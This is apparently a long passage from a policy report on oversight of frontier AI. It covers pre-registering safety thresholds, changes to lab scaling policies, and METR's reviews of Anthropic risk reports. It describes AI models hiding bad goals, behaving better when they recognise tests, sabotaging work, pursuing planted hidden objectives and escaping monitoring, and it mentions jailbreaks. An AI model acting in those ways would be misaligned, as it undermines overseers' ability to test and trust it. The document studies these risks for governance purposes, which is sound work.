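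| Nuclear licensing | Safety analysis | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Staff evaluation and reasons | The commission | Finds weaknesses; its risk totals are unreliable |
| Voluntary AI testing, US and UK | Access to a model | The company | Some test results | Only the company | Too little to judge |
| 2026 executive order | Access for up to 30 days | The company; the NSA decides which models count | The order, but not the framework | Nobody under the order itself | None published |
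| Bills in Congress | Models for testing | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Depends on the final law | The government | None, as they are not in force |

Secrecy is the most serious weakness of the current American arrangement. Hiding the questions in a hacking test is reasonable because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to the test. That reason does not apply to the rules of the review, the names of participating companies or the fact that a reviewer disagreed. The aducanumab reviews were useful to outsiders because they contained objections that the agency had overruled.

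The bills differ on who should do the testing, and the experience of ethics boards is a reason not to let companies choose among private reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading labs. It warns that a mandatory review would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress give CAISI the lead role in evaluation, which intelligence and cyber-defence agencies now largely hold.

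It is hard to predict whether AI reviewers would tend to be too cautious or too lenient. A disaster after an approval would ruin careers, as at the FDA, and that risk encourages caution. But an AI company can complain about a delay much more loudly than patients who have never heard of a delayed drug, and politicians worry about falling behind China. Reviewers might also relax, as NASA's managers did, after a series of approved models caused no visible harm. A published standard would at least let others see whether reviewers were becoming too cautious or too lenient.

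Governments could test reviewers of AI models directly, as the Government Accountability Office tested ethics boards with its invented gel. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the goal. The executive order offers the government "access" to covered models without specifying what kind.

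## Pre-registration: fixing thresholds and predictions before the results

A drug company that agrees on an endpoint before a trial gives up the chance to choose a more flattering one afterwards. Pre-registration extends this discipline to research in general. Scientists make a dated record of their predictions, tests and decision rules before they know the results. An AI company could do the same before it tests a new model, and outsiders could later compare its actions with its stated plans.

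Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. There is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will. If the researchers then write a paper about that one, the drug will appear to work. Naming a single main outcome in advance would have kept the chance of a false success at 5%. Even honest researchers can make this mistake, because once they have seen the results, the outcome that improved can easily seem to be the one that mattered all along.

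Researchers usually register a study on a public website that dates each version of the plan. They may still explore the data in ways they had not planned, as long as they say so.

A registered report goes further, because a journal accepts the study before its results exist. The journal Cortex introduced the format in 2013. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, and reviewers can ask for changes. The editor then promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan, so they no longer need a positive result to get into the journal.

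### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Registration became compulsory for such trials around 2000. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before then found that the treatment significantly improved the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. In 12 of those 25, another outcome related to heart disease improved, so many of the researchers could have claimed a success if they had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results.

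The comparison cannot isolate the effect of registration. Researchers registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. For example, ordinary care for heart disease had improved, which left new treatments less room to improve on it. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, and found that industry sponsorship made no difference to the results and that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo.

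*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is too high to believe. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would find support only 80% of the time.

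The comparison is difficult because researchers chose the format themselves and may have chosen registered reports for ideas they doubted. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies. But among those that tested something new, only half found support for the hypothesis, still far below 96%.

Registration does little unless someone checks the published results against the registered plan. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of a trial's main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some editors disputed the team's assessments, and a registry entry can be vaguer than the full plan. COMPare shows that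 researchers, reviewers and editors at leading journals let undisclosed changes to outcomes through, and that an outsider with the original plan could spot them. It does not show whether registration improves reporting, because it had no unregistered trials for comparison.

### From a trial to a model release

Unlike a drug researcher, an AI lab usually hopes its tests will find nothing. Suppose a model's hacking ability is exactly at the threshold for stronger safeguards, and the lab could measure it in five equally defensible ways, each equally likely to give a result above or below that threshold. If the tests' errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one result will fall below. A team under pressure to release the model could sincerely decide that the test with that result was the best one. Naming the test in advance prevents the team from choosing it after seeing the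 results.

Predictions belong in the registration because companies act on them even when nobody writes them down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI had recorded a forecast of the model's hacking ability, somebody could have asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

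In the equivalent of a registered report, an outside reviewer would approve the tests, the thresholds and the planned response before testing began, and the company would promise to publish the results. Anthropic's first policy did part of this by specifying evaluations in advance and having the board approve them. In October 2024 the company switched to arguing case by case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

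A test designed a year ago may be too easy for today's models. Drug researchers solve a similar problem by registering each trial separately. A lab could likewise keep its general policy flexible and still register the tests for each model a few weeks before running them.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without filters that resist determined attackers. The company makes the promise while the danger is still hypothetical, before it has a finished model and a release date to protect.

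METR introduced the idea to AI companies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy of this type that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

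Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a well-developed example, matched each "capability threshold" with a set of "required safeguards". If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. A company can weaken such a commitment by changing the level of ability that triggers it or what it will do in response, and Anthropic has done both.

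### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned stronger ones, such as security against theft by the most capable states, into industry-wide recommendations that it would not promise to follow alone.

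Anthropic's old policy would have required security against state-level thieves for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The new policy instead promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of Anthropic's AI development, alignment tests and a published risk report. Crossing the threshold no longer stops anything by itself. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of every rival, or if all its rivals at the frontier have strong protections and it does not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that this list omits the most likely situation, a close rival with weaker protections.

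Anthropic's main reason was its argument against pausing alone while rivals carry on. It also said that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". According to GovAI, another reason was that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a very burdensome response. That incentive is real, but it is as good a reason to let someone else make the declaration as to remove the consequences.

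The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The company then reworded two of its thresholds. The table paraphrases them.

| Version | Novel biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The model substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | Lower threshold: it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper threshold: it dramatically accelerates progress |
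| 3.0 (February 2026) | It significantly helps attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | It can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need, with possible damage similar to COVID-19 or worse | It could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

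The current wording on weapons dates from May 2026, when Anthropic said it wanted to track more closely the threat it was concerned about. The change makes the threshold harder to reach in one way, because a model now has to replace a scarce expert. thezvi worries that this leaves out other ways of helping an attacker. But the change also makes the threshold easier to reach, because the damage no longer has to be far worse than that of COVID-19.

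The changes to the research thresholds mostly made them harder to reach. Version 3.0 removed the lower of the two old thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old rule, failing to rule it out would have counted as crossing it. Removing the threshold made little practical difference, because crossing it would only have required a level of security that Anthropic already had and a written case about the risk from misaligned goals, much like the report it had just published for Opus 4.6.

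In April, Anthropic clarified that to meet its threshold, AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it had always meant this. Doubling productivity is easier, since twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which progress would have slowed to half its previous rate as easy improvements ran out, but AI tools doubled it again. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the overall rate would be unchanged, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate does not suggest, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the company assessed its models for its August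 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Safeguard requirements have also changed at convenient times. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next security standard protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its stated reason was that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological threat came from large numbers of users. That reason may be sound, but Anthropic could have thought of it before the standard was about to apply.

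### Better understanding or moving goalposts

Critics say that thresholds move as models approach them. In thezvi's view, if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, labs will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. NASA did something similar when it waived its own launch constraint after damaged seals had caused no disaster. thezvi also expects labs to be cautious with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold. thezvi does not want thresholds that nobody can ever relax, but the bar for relaxing one should be much higher, especially while a model that might cross it is awaiting a decision.

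Anthropic's changes are far more open than the ones COMPare found. It dates every version, gives reasons for its changes and publishes marked-up copies showing most revisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no chance to object beforehand.

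A drug trial can also change its endpoint legitimately if the people making the change have not seen the results. Anthropic's staff could not meet that condition, since they worked with the models every day. The timing fits the critics' account, but it also fits an innocent one, because people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they apply it to a real case. Anthropic could help outsiders decide between these explanations by stating, each time it rewords a threshold, whether any existing model would cross the threshold as previously worded. If none would, the change is probably harmless.

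Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment in a personal capacity, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and may give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They would rather it admitted this than kept a promise it would break, or than used its escape clause and then argued that the added risk was small. They also value the new risk reports and safety goals, but note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

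Honesty about what a company will do helps people judge it, but they now have less to judge it against. Releasing a model in breach of a clear promise is a visible failure. If a company promises only to make a strong argument, thezvi objects, it can nearly always produce one that it finds convincing.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI can also change its framework, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls "a living document", and it can lower its requirements in response to a less careful rival. But when Astra approached the Critical threshold for hacking, OpenAI kept the threshold and concluded that the model had crossed it.

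The weakness was in the response. In its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an online forum, noted that the company had not yet said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI therefore wrote much of the standard after it had the model. The standard was not trivial, since OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the company let some Astra training and testing continue under the new security rules while it was still developing those rules. Because OpenAI was setting the standard while deciding whether it had met it, outsiders can hardly tell whether this amounted to the halt it had promised.

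Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. In the February 2025 version, it said it expected the framework to change substantially, and that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Google DeepMind drew much less criticism, perhaps because it had never seemed to promise more.

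None of the three companies needs an outsider's permission to change a threshold. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework they file under its law, but this does not prevent the change. The companies' thresholds also differ. For automated research, OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, while Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling. If the companies registered their thresholds in a common form, outsiders could at least see which had chosen the looser one.

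### A registration for an imaginary release

A registration can be short. Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March and files the following page on 1 February, before the final tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release Heron to all customers on 1 March |
| Test 1: hacking | Heron gets ten attempts at each of 40 unfamiliar practice networks, with the best tools available. **Threshold:** it takes over four or more without human help |
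| Test 2: biological filters | Twenty paid experts spend ten hours each trying to get past the filters. **Threshold:** any one method gets full answers to three or more of ten forbidden questions |
| Test 3: monitoring | Staff plant 500 harmful actions in records of Heron's work. **Threshold:** the monitors miss more than 25 |
| Action if crossed | Test 1: release only to vetted security firms for 60 days. Test 2: no release until new experts repeat the test and fail. Test 3: no unsupervised use, inside or outside the company |
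| Unfinished test | Counts as crossed |
| Predictions | (a) An outsider publishes a jailbreak that works on most of a fixed list of 50 forbidden requests within 30 days of release: 70%. (b) Heron crosses the threshold in Test 1: 20%. (c) The company has to withdraw Heron for safety reasons within 90 days: 5% |
| Estimate of grave harm | 0.2% within a year, with the reasoning attached |
| Amendments | Before testing starts: allowed, with a date, a reason and the consent of a named reviewer outside the release team. After testing starts: a stricter threshold applies at once, but a looser one applies only to the next model |
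| Publication | All results by 15 March, whether or not the company releases Heron |

The numbers are invented, and a real company would need experts to set them. The rule on amendments lets the company correct a bad threshold for later models, but not for Heron. The rule will sometimes delay a safe model because of a badly designed test, and the company has to accept such delays if outsiders are to believe its commitment. If the delay would itself be dangerous, the company can override the rule, but it must say openly that it did so.

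Publishing some details would help an attacker or let developers train the model to pass the tests. The company could leave those details with an outside reviewer and publish a digital fingerprint of the full document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. A registration also can't cover a danger nobody has thought of. If Heron does something alarming that the three tests weren't designed to find, the company still has to use its judgment and take the behavior into account, even if Heron passes all three.

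Anthropic already publishes dated goals that resemble the predictions in this table. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its public reward programme. It said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and it reported completing the goal on 6 October. Outsiders can check the date, but they can't score "moderate confidence" as they could a probability of 60%.

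### Scoring the forecasts

Outsiders could grade the company's predictions with the Brier score, as the forecasting tournament did. For yes-or-no events it has a simpler form, in which the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The tournament's version also counted the probability that each event would not happen, which doubles every score.

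Suppose an outsider does publish a jailbreak for Heron, but the model stays below the hacking threshold and the company never has to withdraw it.

| Prediction | Probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Public jailbreak within 30 days | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| (b) Crosses the hacking threshold | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| (c) Withdrawal within 90 days | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.044** |

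Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone, even when the score looks excellent. If the company had withdrawn Heron, the last squared gap would have been 0.9025 and the score 0.34, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so a single bad score shows little more than a single bad outcome does.

With more forecasts, outsiders can check the lab's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated lab that gave 100 events a 70% chance each would usually see between 61 and 79 of them happen. A lab that registered ten predictions of all kinds per release would have a hundred after ten releases, but outsiders would need several times as many to check each level of probability separately. A lab could also improve its record by predicting only easy things, so an outsider should choose some of the questions.

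The score rewards honesty on average. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when q equals p. The penalty for error is easy to see for common events, where saying 20% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.09 to the expected score.

The penalty for understating a risk almost vanishes when the disaster is rare. If Heron's true risk of grave harm is 2% and the company says 0.2%, its expected score is worse by only 0.0003. After every harmless release, the company scores slightly better than a rival that correctly said 2%, so a record of forecasts has the same weakness as a record of releases.

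Good calibration on jailbreaks is only weak evidence that a company's estimate of catastrophic risk is accurate. It suggests that the company's forecasters are careful and willing to admit doubt. But they get regular feedback about jailbreaks and none about catastrophes, and the two may have different causes. Even for common misbehaviour, where OpenAI's forecasts were usually accurate, one was far too low.

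Poor calibration is more informative than good calibration. If a company gives 40 events a 5% chance each and 12 of them happen instead of the expected two, its forecasters are badly overconfident even about events they can learn from experience to predict. Nobody should then accept their estimate of 0.2% for something they have never seen.

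## Published risk reports and what outside reviewers found in them

Outsiders can't check a company's estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe against results, so they have to examine the evidence and reasoning behind it. Premise 4 is that companies can make both visible. The best test of this premise so far is a series of reviews by METR, which between October 2025 and November 2026 examined five of Anthropic's written arguments that its models posed little risk.

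### What a risk report has to contain

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, each risk report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a single date, no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model the public can use, and any model used only by staff that Anthropic judges to significantly raise the risk from misaligned goals or automated research.

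The report must show which threats Anthropic considered and why, how each model did in tests, and how well the safeguards work. It must assess how much risk remains from each threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and why. Anthropic promises to admit when a risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its models add little to the risk rivals already create.

In each report, Anthropic must also disclose where its safeguards departed from the last report's description and which of its published safety goals it missed. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic lowered its confidence in a February rating after finding that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors. Anthropic must also revisit decisions made between reports to start using a powerful model internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable "in light of any noteworthy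 new information". That wording combines the question of whether a decision was reasonable given what staff knew with the question of whether they would make it again today. Hindsight bias is likely to affect both answers unless a reviewer answers the first question before considering the second.

Anthropic may redact passages to obey the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous details from attackers. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to people other than the officer who runs it.

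The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic therefore largely decides whether it needs a reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require, and describes the practice as an experiment.

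In a full outside review, the reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether its redactions were justified. The reviewer also explains any disagreements and what would reduce the risk. The separate yearly check of procedural compliance does not assess whether any part of a report is convincing.

### October 2025: a wrong answer corrected

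The first of the five reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions they take on their own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the data used to train future models. Its case rested on three general claims: the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, they could not hide their reasoning during such tasks, and they were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

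METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the second claim went too far. Anthropic expected a deceptive plan to show up in the reasoning that a model usually writes out before it acts. METR replied that a model might conceal a bad goal by habit, without reasoning about it in writing, especially if training had taught it to. The model might also recognise a safety test and behave better during it without writing down that it had done so. METR called these issues significant, by which it means that they create real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion.

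The most useful part of the review was a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing about misbehaviour may learn to stop writing about it but continue to misbehave. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

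Readers of the published report could not have found this mistake, and the company's own experts had missed it. The correction is good evidence that outside questions can improve the substance of a safety argument as well as its presentation. An early draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the objections.

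METR had to take many other answers on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each model. It also wanted to check for inconsistencies by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers.

METR judged the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing information in general terms. It also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models in advance and put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a report of finding nothing concerning would be stronger evidence. The review came out on 28 October, five months after Anthropic first applied its new safeguards to Opus 4, so it could affect later decisions but not that release.

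### March 2026: weeks of harmless use

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same kind of argument for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the conclusion, which this time was that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was again that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

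METR's (2026) review of the company's reasoning relied partly on the outcome. In its summary, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

Weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about a rare disaster, for the same reasons as a short run of harmless releases, and successful sabotage might go unnoticed anyway. The absence of a dramatic new ability in that time is better evidence, because many users test the limits of a new model and those who find something astonishing tend to publish it. METR was right to use that evidence when estimating what the model could do. But the people who approved the release didn't have it when they made their decision, so it can't count in their favour.

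### May 2026: a survey of 16 staff

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the clearest case of a correct conclusion with inadequate support. The section concerns the danger that AI could take over scientific research and produce hazardous technology, including more capable AI, faster than anyone could prepare for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing such a catastrophe was very low because the model could not yet do the work of even an entry-level researcher at the company.

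Most of Anthropic's usual tests could no longer support this claim because its models had reached the top of the scale, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

The lowest-probability answer in the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

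Eleven employees chose "Unlikely" and five gave other answers. Anthropic then contacted those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But the procedure could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the 11 had answered "Unlikely" because they misread the question, nobody would have asked them about it.

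Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not give a direct answer. In its original review, METR (2026) called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

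One answer out of 16 changes the numbers very little. The bigger problem is that the word "none" hid the only unresolved case from readers, and METR learned about it only from private correspondence. Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing the detail. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it prepared a second version of its review without this objection.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. It opened with a statement that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because its own experiments on software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

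Better survey answers would still have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously without full automation. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose what to study, progress might become dangerously fast. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

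METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model doing so in any dangerous field.

METR graded Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low separately from the reasoning behind it, marking the conclusion "agree" and the reasoning as having significant issues. Someone judging by outcomes would give Anthropic full marks, since nothing happened. Later evidence showed that the February conclusion was probably right, but it did not make the February survey any more informative.

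Anthropic also had internal data on the pace of its research and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, so this was not entirely luck. Its executives may also have had good reasons that weren't in the report. But the weakness of the written case would matter for the next model, because the same survey could have given the same reassuring answers even if the risk had risen a lot.

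### October 2026: a review of the text alone

Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long, far longer than anything METR had reviewed before. Anthropic divided its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims and listed limitations, including the possibility that its models recognised tests more often than it believed. The report also included a review of the argument by Claude, which may well spot errors but is hardly an independent judge of whether models like itself can be trusted.

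Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument and conclusions that don't follow, but they are much less likely to find a false statement of fact, such as the one METR had uncovered a year earlier by asking follow-up questions.

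### November 2026: low risk, but perhaps past the threshold

The August report also covered automated research. Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk "low" but, according to ai.rud.is, was less confident in that rating than before because its best tests had again stopped being informative.

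METR then received much deeper access. Anthropic gave it data on how it trained its models and how much computing power it used, along with test scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. (Mowshowitz also writes as thezvi.)

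METR published its review of the August report the same day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible because the threshold measures how fast AI is improving, not how dangerous today's models are. The July wording requires progress to double, plausibly because of AI, and to seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

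Anthropic's example of a doubling is a field where computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so the pace of progress has doubled if that happens in one year.

The central estimate was about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the chance that progress had doubled was roughly even. The estimate was for October, but the models in question dated from July, when progress may have been slower. "Plausible" is therefore a fair description. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

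Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Because its policy used the words "observe or expect", Anthropic could make the announcement without conceding that the August report had been wrong.

Anthropic and METR could both be right, since METR was judging July's models and Anthropic was describing its expectations in November. But if expectations count, and Anthropic's researchers already foresaw a doubling in August, the company should have declared the threshold crossed then. A forecast of the rate of progress, published with the August report, would have let outsiders check what the researchers expected.

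The announcement also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The policy requires one when a report on a model that crosses the threshold is heavily redacted. If Anthropic met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that none of its current models has crossed it.

### Evidence that only METR could see

People without access to Anthropic's internal data could not have settled the dispute. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including unreleased models makes that argument much harder to believe and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

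METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot repeat its analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their work. This is a serious concern, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger under discussion. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

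METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about them. An outsider who accepts the conclusion is therefore trusting METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

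Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which she wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Accountants can audit a company's books because there are settled rules for keeping them, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify or refute. If METR and Anthropic share a mistaken assumption, a private review could miss it, but other researchers might notice it if the evidence were published.

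Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence, which would let lawmakers examine it without publishing it, though they would need expert help to interpret it.

### The terms of review

METR has disclosed the terms of most of this work. The table covers four of the five reviews and METR's pre-release test of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

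| Date | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal review, written and spoken answers, one structured staff interview | Check it for confidential information | No changes |
| May 2026 | Report, private supplement, correspondence | Redact it or veto publication | Neither |
| September 2026 (Mythos 5.1) | Test scores and answers from Anthropic, one interview, ten working days of testing | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
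| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Redact it or veto publication | Neither; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know it is there. Throughout the May review, METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, which reduced this danger because people would have asked why if the review had not appeared. METR also published a very critical assessment under those terms, which suggests that the veto did not intimidate it much.

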